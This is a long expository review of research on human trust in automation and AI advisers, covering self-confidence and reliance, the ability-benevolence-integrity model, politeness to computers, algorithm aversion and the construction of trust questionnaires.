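Unlike plant operators, people who use AI often see the machine's answer first and then decide whether to accept it. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how people's confidence in AI and in themselves changes with experience and how it affects this decision. They found that self-confidence influenced whether people took an AI's advice, as one would expect from Lee and Moray's account.

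People can also weigh their trust in an AI against their self-confidence one answer at a time. They are more likely to take its advice when it displays high confidence and they have little confidence in their own answer. However, displaying the AI's confidence does not reliably improve decisions, probably partly because people misjudge their own ability. Overconfident people may reject correct advice even when the displayed confidence is high, and underconfident people may accept incorrect advice.

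Lee and Moray's model subtracts self-confidence from trust as if they were separate, but AI may affect both. When people make decisions in groups, their confidence levels converge and stay aligned when they later decide alone. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI's stated confidence affects its users' self-confidence in the same way. If so, a chatbot that always sounds certain could raise both a user's trust in it and her self-confidence, and the difference between them might hardly change.

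Experience with AI can also change people's own judgments. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions with advice from an AI. Their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. A plant operator's skill at manual control is at least partly independent of the automatic controller, but after a few sessions the AI may have partly shaped these participants' own estimates.

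The largest source of evidence here about generative AI at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. It kept 319 responses after removing 14 of low quality. Each participant described three real tasks, which left 936 usable examples: 374 of creating something, 303 of finding or working with information and 259 of getting advice. For each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had thought critically, and whether AI had made various kinds of thinking take more or less effort.

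Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to when they had more confidence in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. The analysis accounted for each person contributing several examples, and for differences in task type, age, gender, occupation, general trust in generative AI and general tendency to reflect. Participants with more confidence in the AI also tended to say that critical thinking took less effort, while those with more confidence in themselves tended to say it took more, particularly when evaluating and applying the AI's responses.

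These directions fit Lee and Moray's account, but the survey did not test it directly. Every example came from someone who had already chosen to use AI, so the results concern what people did with its output rather than whether they chose to use it. This behavior is closer to monitoring, and the link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking resembles Muir and Moray's finding that operators watched trusted automation less. The researchers also treated the two kinds of confidence as separate influences and did not test whether the difference between them mattered.

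Self-report also cannot establish how carefully people checked the AI's work. The researchers asked about actions, such as verifying an answer, because people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. They also gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped everyone understand the term but may have led some to recognise it in whatever they had done. A confident expert may check more, or may just be more willing to call a quick glance critical thinking. Someone who reported no critical thinking may have accepted a mistake, or may have known from experience that the AI handled that task well.

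The survey cannot show what caused what, either. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, but people who rarely check will find fewer mistakes, which could keep their confidence high. Skill could also produce the link with self-confidence, since people who know a subject well have good reason to feel confident and are better at noticing errors in the answer. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change people's self-confidence without changing their skill, give them AI answers of known quality, and record which ones they checked.

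## The ability, benevolence and integrity model and its use for AI

In Lee and Moray's equations, trust is a single rating that rises and falls with a machine's performance. Management researchers studied why one person trusts another at work. Earlier studies had produced long lists of causes, one with ten items. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reduced them to three judgments about the other person: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts them) and integrity (their principles). Later researchers applied these judgments to websites, shopping software and AI. Ability is easy to apply to a machine, but researchers disagree about what benevolence and integrity could mean for one.

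### The parts of the model

*Ability* is the set of skills that makes someone effective in a particular area. It is specific to the task, so a manager may trust an analyst with a forecast but not with a difficult customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which a person believes that someone wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being obliged to or rewarded for it. *Integrity* is the perception that someone keeps to principles the perceiver finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in the eyes of a person who rejects that principle. Mayer and colleagues point out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list for public speakers: intelligence, character and goodwill.

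The model leaves out predictability, which was one of Muir's three grounds for trust. Mayer and colleagues excluded it because predictable behaviour does not always increase trust. For example, a boss who always punishes staff for reporting bad news is predictable, but this does not make them more willing to report it.

The model also includes *propensity to trust*, a person's stable tendency to trust others. Propensity matters most before she knows anything about the other party, and it can also affect how much weight she gives to later evidence.

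Propensity and the three judgments together produce trust, which in this model is a willingness to be vulnerable. The trustor takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness, for example by delegating a task, which Mayer and colleagues call *risk-taking in relationship*. She does so if her trust exceeds the *perceived risk*, meaning the gains and losses she thinks the situation could bring, apart from her opinion of the particular person.

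### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager is deciding whether to let a new employee handle an important account alone. On his first day, she can rely only on her general propensity to trust. Over the next few weeks, she sees that he knows the products and stays calm on difficult calls, which raises her opinion of his ability. His former boss tells her that he keeps promises and admits mistakes, which raises her opinion of his integrity. She still has little evidence of his benevolence towards her. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because other people can report on it, and benevolence to matter more as the two people deal with each other.

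The manager is now fairly willing to rely on him. But the client is threatening to leave, so the perceived risk exceeds her trust and she keeps the account. A month later the client signs a two-year contract. Her trust has not changed, but a mistake would now do less harm, so she hands over the account and stops reading his emails to the client. If she had kept reading them, she would have taken less risk.

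Then he quotes the wrong price and the firm loses money. In the model, this outcome changes her trust through the three judgments, so its effect depends on how she explains it. If he misread the price list, she will doubt his ability. If he noticed the error and hid it, she will doubt his integrity. If he let her take the blame, she will doubt his benevolence. Lee and Moray's equation includes only the size of a fault and its effect on performance, so it would predict the same loss of trust in all three cases.

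The comparison between trust and perceived risk is harder to apply because it requires a common scale, which Mayer and colleagues do not provide. The model therefore predicts that higher stakes will make the manager less likely to delegate, but not how high they must be before she refuses. It also does not include her confidence in handling the account herself as a separate factor, though Lee and Moray found self-confidence very important. Self-confidence could enter the model only through what Mayer and colleagues call context, which includes the alternatives open to her.

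### Evidence from workplaces

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, tested the model by combining 132 samples of adults in work or other task-focused settings. Judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity all correlated strongly with trust. They then estimated the link between each judgment and trust, holding the other two judgments and propensity to trust constant. The last column of the table below, calculated from their published correlations, shows how much of the variation in trust each of these four factors explains that the other three do not.

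| | Correlation with trust | Link with the others held constant | Variation explained by this item alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 | about 8% |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 | about 3% |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 | about 1% |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 | about 1% |

Together, the four items explain about 55% of the variation in trust, but their unique contributions add up to only about 13 of those percentage points. The rest is shared, because people who rate a manager as able also tend to rate him as kind and principled (the correlations between the three judgments range from 0.62 to 0.68).

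Good managers may really have all three qualities, or liking someone may raise every rating. The concepts also overlap. Colquitt and colleagues note that caring counts as benevolence and a sense of justice as integrity, while researchers on workplace justice treat caring as part of just treatment. Questionnaires can therefore hardly separate the effect of principles from the effects of the other judgments, so the 1% for integrity does not show that people disregard principles.

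Colquitt and colleagues give theoretical reasons for treating ability, benevolence and integrity as separate. Ability concerns whether someone can do what is needed, while benevolence and integrity concern whether they will. They also suggest that integrity gives people a rational reason to trust, while benevolence can create an emotional attachment, which is close to what other researchers call affective trust.

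How much each judgment matters may depend on the relationship. Integrity had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in leaders but only 0.13 with trust in coworkers, perhaps because a leader has more power to exploit people. The coworker figure comes from just four samples. Ability seemed to matter more in manufacturing jobs than in managerial ones, but there were few studies.

Trust had a correlation of 0.42 with risk-taking, which included delegating important tasks, sharing information openly and choosing not to monitor someone. This supports the model's claim that willingness leads to action. But ability and integrity were also weakly related to risk-taking when trust was held constant, whereas in the original model they affect it only through trust. Many of the studies took all their measures from the same people at the same time, which can inflate correlations and leaves unclear whether good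 opinions of a manager produce trust or result from it.

### The problem of motives

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable. If a machine is like the weather in this respect, people can predict it and take risks on it but cannot trust it in the model's sense. Friedman, Kahn and Howe took this position in 2000, writing that "people trust people, not technology".

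One possible answer, similar to the one Lee and See gave for automation, is that the words refer to the people behind the machine. On this view, someone who calls a chatbot honest means that its maker did not design it to deceive her. Users do seem able to think about the maker separately. In *Same Same But Different?*, Söllner surveyed 234 students when a European university introduced a new information system and found that they distinguished between trust in the system and trust in its provider. Similarly, a customer may trust her bank but doubt that its worn cash machine will return her card.

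If people can trust a provider and doubt its system, or the reverse, a judgment of the provider cannot replace a judgment of the system. A user may also have several organisations to judge. *IT's a matter of trust*, which includes a review of 214 empirical studies, covers trust in those who source, operate and govern a technology as well as in the technology itself. When a shop puts another company's language model on its website, a customer may trust the model's developer but suspect the shop of steering her towards expensive products. Integrity applies to a developer better than benevolence does. A developer can keep to principles that a user accepts, but it probably does not know her, so it can hardly have the personal attachment that a mentor has to a junior colleague.

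Another answer is to judge the system by its behaviour. For instance, an adviser's bias shows in the products it recommends, whatever its motives. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, argue that people can make themselves vulnerable to an object whether or not it has a will. They note that someone who needs a brain surgeon relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, since almost every doctor will try to operate well. If trust in a surgeon can rest on competence, trust in a machine can too. But the example works because the patient doesn't doubt the surgeon's motives. A patient who suspected the surgeon of recommending the operation for the fee would want to know about those motives as well as the surgeon's skill.

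Researchers can still apply the model to AI because it concerns perceptions. Mayer and colleagues describe how one person judges another, and that judgment can affect her behaviour even if it is wrong. If a user believes that a chatbot cares about her, she may be more likely to follow its advice, and a psychologist can study this without settling whether the chatbot cares about anything. Perceptions are enough to predict reliance but not to decide whether it is appropriate, because believing that a system is benevolent when it isn't does not protect the user from bad advice.

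### Functionality, helpfulness and reliability

McKnight and colleagues did not try to find motives in machines. They replaced each judgment about people with a belief about technology:

| Judgment about a person | Belief about a technology | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | It has the features to do what she needs |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It provides adequate and responsive help |
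| Integrity | Reliability | It consistently operates properly |

For example, a spreadsheet user may believe that the program can draw the chart she wants, that its help menu will explain how, and that it won't crash while she works. McKnight and colleagues also replaced propensity to trust people with propensity to trust technology in general. They added beliefs about safeguards such as guarantees and technical support, which can lead people to expect success regardless of the product's own qualities. The later article, *Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011), validated questionnaire measures for the framework.

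Replacing integrity with reliability and benevolence with helpfulness avoids asking people whether a spreadsheet is honest, but it loses part of the original meaning. Integrity requires principles that the user accepts, while reliability requires only consistent operation. A shopping adviser that always recommended its owner's products would be reliable, whether or not users accepted that principle. Helpfulness is even further from benevolence, because a program can have a clear help menu without serving the user's interests.

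Chatbots also make these beliefs harder to tell apart. Help is a separate feature of a spreadsheet, but giving help is most of what a chatbot does, so someone who rates a chatbot's functionality and then its helpfulness may be answering almost the same question twice. Neither rating covers whether the chatbot's advice favours the user or somebody else.

### How people judged a shopping adviser

In the early 2000s, the spread of recommendation agents, programs that ask shoppers about their needs and suggest products, made it important to ask whose interests software serves. A user may worry that such an agent is incompetent, and also that it works for the shop or manufacturer rather than for her. In *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (2004), Wang and Benbasat measured judgments of competence, benevolence and integrity in an experiment, with competence replacing the original model's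 ability.

The participants were 120 students who did not own a digital camera. Each used a simulated agent to choose one camera for a friend and another for a relative, and wrote down reasons for both choices. Every student received $15, and the best justifications earned more, up to $200, which gave students some reason to take the advice seriously. The agents differed in how much explanation they gave. Afterwards the students rated the "virtual advisor" from 1 to 9 on statements such as "this virtual advisor puts my interest first" and "this virtual advisor is honest".

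Average ratings were 5.55 for competence, 6.18 for benevolence and 6.04 for integrity. Benbasat and Wang concluded in a journal article on the same model, *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents* (2005), that consumers treat these agents as social actors and see human qualities in them, such as benevolence and integrity.

The ratings show that people will answer such questions about software, but they are weaker evidence that people credit it with motives. The midpoint of the scale was 5, so the average student agreed only mildly. Calling the program an "advisor" may have encouraged students to think of it as a person, though the researchers chose the word because it was easier to understand than "recommendation agent". One of the three integrity statements was that the advisor gave unbiased recommendations, and someone could agree with that while thinking of the program only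 as a fair sorting tool.

Competence was fairly distinct from integrity (a correlation of 0.34) but not from benevolence (0.65). Adjusting for measurement error, as Colquitt and colleagues did, raises these correlations to about 0.43 and 0.80. The students therefore separated competence from benevolence less clearly than people do when they rate colleagues. Similar wording probably contributed. One competence statement was that the adviser "has the ability to understand my needs and preferences", and one benevolence statement was that it "wants to understand" them. A student who received a suitable camera had reason to agree with both.

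Wang and Benbasat combined the three judgments into one trust score, so they did not report how well each predicted the intention to use the agent. A rough estimate from their published correlations gives standardised weights of 0.31 for competence, 0.27 for benevolence and close to zero for integrity, each with the other two judgments held constant. This is the same order as in workplaces, although 120 people are too few to show that competence matters more than benevolence. The study also measured only intention, just after a task in which nobody had to buy a camera, and shoppers spending their own money might care more about bias.

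### Which beliefs suit which technology

Researchers needed to know when to use each of the two sets of beliefs. In an early comparison, *Predicting Facebook Continuance Intention* (2009), Lankton and McKnight asked college-aged Facebook users about both the human judgments and their technological substitutes. The two sets had similar effects on willingness to depend on the site.

Facebook may have been a special case. Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011), in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, proposed that the human judgments would have more influence when a technology seemed more human, and that the technological beliefs would have more influence when it seemed less human. Their three examples were Facebook as the most human, a recommendation agent in the middle, and the database program Microsoft Access as the least human.

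*Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) compared two technologies that users saw as differing in humanness. Trust beliefs that matched a technology's perceived humanness had stronger effects on the outcomes than beliefs that did not. A second study examined what makes a technology seem human. The factors included social presence (the sense of being with someone else) and the opportunities a technology offers for social interaction.

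Seeming human may not by itself justify using ability, benevolence and integrity for chatbots, which converse in ordinary language, because humanness can have different sources. Facebook connects its users with real people, so someone who calls it benevolent may be thinking partly of her friends. A chatbot's social presence comes from the software's own words. Users might give both equally high ratings for humanness while having quite different things in mind.

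The match also helps predict use, but it does not show that users' beliefs about the system are accurate. If perceived benevolence predicts who will use a human-like system, it is useful to include in a questionnaire, even if the system is not benevolent. A designer could also raise the ratings by making an unreliable system seem more human, which would increase users' trust without giving them a better reason for it.

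### The three judgments and language models

Language models handle many kinds of task, so any one of the three judgments is unlikely to always predict trust best. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) applies the framework to the trust that language models place in people. It points out that ability may matter most for technical work and integrity for sensitive or ethically charged matters, and that individuals may also weigh the judgments differently. The same person might care mainly about a chatbot's ability when she asks it to correct a formula, and about its integrity when she asks whether to report her employer.

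It is also harder to tell whether an error reflects poor ability or poor integrity when it comes from a chatbot rather than a colleague. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a cold remedy is safe with her prescription and cites a medical guideline that does not exist. If a pharmacist had done this, she would ask whether he was mistaken or lying, and lower her rating of his ability or his integrity accordingly. With a chatbot, she may be unable to tell, and the distinction may not even apply, so she might lower both ratings after a single error. A high correlation between ability and integrity ratings would then reflect the ambiguity of the evidence, and not just a general like or dislike of the system.

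Two users could rate a chatbot's benevolence very differently even if it gave them exactly the same answers. Mayer and colleagues suggest that strict control in an organisation can prevent trust from developing, because people attribute good behaviour to the rules rather than to character. By the same reasoning, a user who thinks a company trained its chatbot to sound caring should take little reassurance from its tone, while another user may hear the same words as concern for her.

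Experiments could separate the judgments better than surveys by changing one quality at a time. *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (2016), also by Wang and Benbasat, took a step in this direction by examining whether experiences with recommendation agents, such as good advice and low effort, affect belief in competence differently from beliefs in benevolence and integrity. For a language model, researchers could keep the accuracy of the answers constant and tell some users that a sponsor had paid for certain recommendations. If people make the distinctions in the model, ratings of integrity and benevolence should fall while ratings of ability stay about the same. If all three fell equally, that would suggest users were expressing one general opinion of the system in all three ratings.

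## Whether people trust machines as they trust people

Muir based her theory on research about couples, and the ability, benevolence and integrity model began as an account of trust between managers and their staff. Applying either to machines assumes that people trust machines much as they trust each other. Experiments since the 1990s support this assumption in some respects and contradict it in others, especially in how people react to mistakes.

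### Politeness to computers

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University made the boldest case that people respond to machines as they respond to people. Nass and colleagues held that people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, a claim known as *computers are social actors*. One such rule is politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) point out that if they phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably call it fine, but might be less positive if somebody else phoned. They wanted to know whether people are equally tactful about a computer when they rate it on the same computer.

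Their best-known test of this, published in 1994, had 30 Stanford undergraduates in three groups of ten. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure:

1. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student rated how much she already knew about each. The experimenter said the computer would choose facts to suit her, but everyone saw the same ones.
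2. She took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. The computer told every student that she had answered the same eight questions correctly. It also displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor, so that the polite response would be to agree.
4. She gave 21 ratings of the sessions, on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical computer in the next room, and the third on paper.

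The researchers removed anything that might make the computer seem human. It had no voice or face, and its text used "this computer" rather than "I". Even so, students gave an average rating of 5.6 when they answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on the different one. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to vary more.

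Reeves and Nass explained the result by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so they argued that the brain responds automatically to social behaviour from any source. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they saw as a conscious belief that a thing has human traits. If the response is automatic, knowing about computers should not prevent it, and they claimed to have found it in every group they tested.

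The politeness experiment bears on trust only indirectly. A student who is being polite rates the tutor more highly than she privately thinks it deserves, so her high rating doesn't mean that she would rely on it. As Shechtman and Horowitz describe the method, Nass and his colleagues took a well-established finding about people, replaced one person with a computer, and looked for a similar result. This can show that a social rule extends to computers, but not that it applies to them as strongly as to people, because the experiment includes no human partner for comparison. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that comparison and found that participants deferred more to the interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer.

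### Whether the effect has lasted

In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or a different one, and the spread of the answers did not differ either. The sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one, but not a slight one.

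Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, and had never used one that commented on their work. Earlier studies only partly fit this explanation. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, as she would expect, but not to a text chatbot in 2003, even though chatbots were hardly familiar then either.

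Other explanations are possible. The original study had only ten students per group, so the difference it found may have been exaggerated or even a fluke, in which case nothing has changed since 1994. Heyselaar also notes that people now tend to assume that computers share data, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. Both of her averages were close to the original same-computer average, as they would be if everyone was being polite. But the averages may not be comparable, because Dutch students in 2022 may use a rating scale differently from Californians in 1994.

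*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the social response should still apply to chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and behave far more socially. But *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed the AI in 250,000 conversations, and found that 81.5% were blunt (terse commands with no softening) and only 5.6% were polite. Bluntness is not quite the behaviour that Nass studied, because leaving out "please" is different from criticising someone to their face.

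*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite AI systems to be more trustworthy, even though their own politeness towards AI declines over an interaction, and faster than it does between humans. The effect of a chatbot's conversational style may be weakening. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which closely repeated a 2019 experiment, found that a conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

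### Why a machine's mistake may cost more trust

People know that colleagues make mistakes, but they may expect a machine to make none. Researchers call this expectation the *perfect automation schema*. People who hold it would trust an unfamiliar machine readily and then lose that trust sharply when it errs, because the error contradicts what they expected.

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues developed the idea in experiments on military decision aids. Students looked at photographs of Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. A decision aid called a "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at first considered the detector trustworthy but distrusted it after seeing it make errors, even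 when it was reliable.

Students kept more of their trust if the researchers explained why the detector might err. Someone who knows the detector looks for contrasts that suggest a human shape can see how a shadow might fool it, and need not conclude that it is useless. But the explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted, so it prevented some disuse at the risk of encouraging misuse.

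The schema seems to consist of two separate beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a questionnaire that measures *high expectations* with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions," and *all-or-none thinking* with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." The two were weakly correlated, and only all-or-none thinking predicted a loss of trust after errors. A person may therefore expect a lot of a machine and still keep trusting it after a mistake, provided she doesn't take the mistake to mean that the machine is broken.

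All-or-none thinking is sometimes sensible. A pocket calculator that gives a wrong sum is probably faulty and will give more, whereas a colleague who adds up wrongly may just be tired. One error is weaker evidence of more errors for a chatbot than for a calculator, because a chatbot can get one question wrong and the next one right without anything having broken.

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, combined such findings into a framework of how trust in human and automated aids develops. They suggested giving automated aids features that would make people respond to them more as they respond to each other. De Visser and colleagues (2016) tested such designs by varying how human an adviser seemed while its advice got worse. People's trust in the more humanlike advisers fell more slowly. That helps if an adviser has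 made one untypical mistake, but these advisers were becoming less reliable, so people's trust in the more humanlike ones matched their actual reliability less well.

It is uncertain how far the schema applies to chatbots. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* uses it to explain why many people trusted ChatGPT's output before they learned that it could invent references. New users today have usually heard that chatbots make mistakes, and they often see a warning saying so. If they do not expect perfection, a single error should surprise them less.

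### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported an apparently opposite effect, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

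These results are compatible because participants in the 2015 experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while those in the 2019 experiments generally had not. A person who expects an algorithm to perform well could show appreciation at first and aversion after seeing it err.

How much people rely on a machine also depends on the choice researchers give them. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, compare two versions of the soldier experiment, each with about 200 photographs. In one version, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In the other version, students gave their own answers first. Afterwards, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the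 detector's on ten randomly selected trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct decision. Among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions.

Nearly a quarter of the students who preferred their own decisions said they trusted the detector less than themselves, which is the comparison in Lee and Moray's model. But neither version included a human adviser, so the 81% may reflect a preference for one's own judgment over anyone else's rather than an aversion to machines. Logg and colleagues likewise found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and another person's.

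Trust also depends on the subject of the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) notes that people generally accept algorithms for decisions based on data but hesitate over subjective ones, particularly moral ones. Risk may also lead people to favour human advice. In a study by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), *In Automation We Trust?*, participants received conflicting advice from a human and an automated aid, and perceived risk increased their trust in the human.

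People do not seem reluctant to take a language model's advice on factual questions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice presented as coming from a language model. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their answer 58% of the time. This barely improved their accuracy, because the advice, which actually came from earlier participants, was right about as often as their original answers.

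### The same advice from a person or a language model

Researchers can test whether people distrust AI itself by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) did this with written comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI. With no label, it was 2.71, which was not significantly different from the AI figure. The human label therefore raised trust, but there was no sign that the AI label lowered it.

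A professional title has a similar effect. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the advice on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference was smaller when they judged whether the patient should follow the advice, with the human nurse scoring 3.36 out of 4 and the two AI sources about 3.2.

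The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Average credibility was 3.46 for the expected advice and 3.12 for the surprising advice. This gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. It did not differ significantly between human and AI sources, so people apparently judged plausibility the same way for both.

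Participants also rated each source's competence and benevolence on seven-point scales. The human nurse scored 5.6 for competence and 5.4 for benevolence, while both AI sources scored between 4.7 and 4.9 on each. So people rated the AI sources lower on competence as well as benevolence. But the benevolence questions covered things like bias and telling the whole story, rather than whether the source cared.

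The human advantage also depends on what people think of the profession. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as slightly less benevolent (−0.13). They did not rate ChatGPT as more competent.

Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times*. They gave the model one of his replies so that it could imitate his style. They then divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose a human expert's advice over an AI's 72.6% of the time. The second read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and chose the human's 53.2% of the time. The third read the same advice without labels and chose the human's 46.3% of the time.

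The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that reading good advice overcomes much of the initial reluctance, but the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. Comparing the second and third groups is a fairer test of the label, and the human label made a difference of only about seven percentage points between them.

People may even prefer the machine when the alternative is an ordinary stranger. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others discussed it with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard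 deviations. But the advice also differed. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 64.5, and it gave facts and reasons more often. It also endorsed the person's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

Greater trust did not change how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that when advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested similar ones, averaging £36.70 and £35.90. Following either adviser would have led people to give about the same, even if they trusted one more.

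These experiments give little evidence of a general preference for humans or for AI. Participants rated AI below a nurse, above an untrained stranger, and roughly the same as a professional ethicist after reading the advice. They seem to compare a particular machine with a particular kind of person, much as they would compare two human advisers. Labels may matter more when the relationship itself is the goal. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI did so only when it was labelled as human.

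### Which parts of human trust carry over

People judge machines in many of the same ways they judge other people, but they care much less about what machines think of them. *The dynamics of trust*, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, shows both tendencies in two experiments with a simulated industrial process. Operators could hand tasks to an automatic controller or, in an equivalent situation, to a human partner. Trust affected their decisions in the same general way in both cases, though less strongly with a human partner.

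The second experiment suggests why. When operators worked with a human partner, their decisions also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner, but this made no difference when they worked with automation. For example, an operator might hesitate to take a job back from a colleague for fear of seeming unfair or difficult, but she can switch off a pump without that worry. Muir's theory and the ability, benevolence and integrity model describe how much a person trusts a partner, but not how trustworthy the person thinks they appear to that partner.

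When a machine fails them, people seem to distinguish between a mistake and a deliberate choice, as they do when a person fails them. In an experiment that Kox (2025) reports, participants went on a simulated military mission behind a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, who warned them of danger. After leading them into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired participants' judgments of its ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only their judgment of its ability. The results were the same for both partners. However, the human was virtual too, and participants might have reacted more strongly to a real colleague who had knowingly put them at risk.

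People's consideration for each other carries over less well to robots. *One size fits all?* took a task that measures how considerate people are towards each other and adapted it for robots. Participants were less considerate towards the robots than people are towards humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots. The paper also cites experiments in which people cooperated more with humans than with robots in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can gain by betraying the other.

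## How trust is measured and how well it predicts reliance

In some of the experiments described so far, researchers asked people how much they trusted a machine. In others, they recorded whether people took its advice. Studies that collected both measures suggest that it is a mistake to substitute one for the other, as researchers have sometimes done.

### From words to a questionnaire

Early researchers wrote their trust questions to fit a theory, as Muir did with predictability, dependability and faith. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, started from the words that people connect with trust. Their scale, which reached a journal in 2000, became the most widely used questionnaire in the field. They built it in four steps:

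1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, and judged words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. The researchers dropped most of the irrelevant or ambiguous words and kept 96.
2. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some had people in mind, some automated systems, and some trust in general. The researchers kept 30 words.
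3. Thirty more people rated how similar these words were to each other, two at a time, which took 435 comparisons.
4. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, sorted the words, and the researchers wrote a statement for each of 12 groups.

The first five statements express distrust, saying that the system is deceptive, acts in an underhanded way or will cause harm, and that the user is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven say that the system is dependable and reliable, has integrity and provides security, and that the user is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

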